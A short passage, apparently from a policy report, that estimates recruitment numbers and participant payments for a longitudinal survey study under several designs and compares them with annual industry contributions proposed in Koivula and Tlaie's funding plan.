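The study's design affects its cost more than the price of each survey does. The five-survey schedule suggested earlier reduces payments to about $105,000, but it shows less precisely when any change happened. If half the participants drop out instead of a quarter, the study needs 6,280 recruits and up to $408,000 in payments. An encouragement study in which the nudge changes the behaviour of only half the group needs about 16,740 recruits and up to $1.09 million in payments.

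Even so, these are small sums for the industry. The smallest annual contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's plan, $9.5 million from one company, would pay for seven such trials at $1.33 million each.
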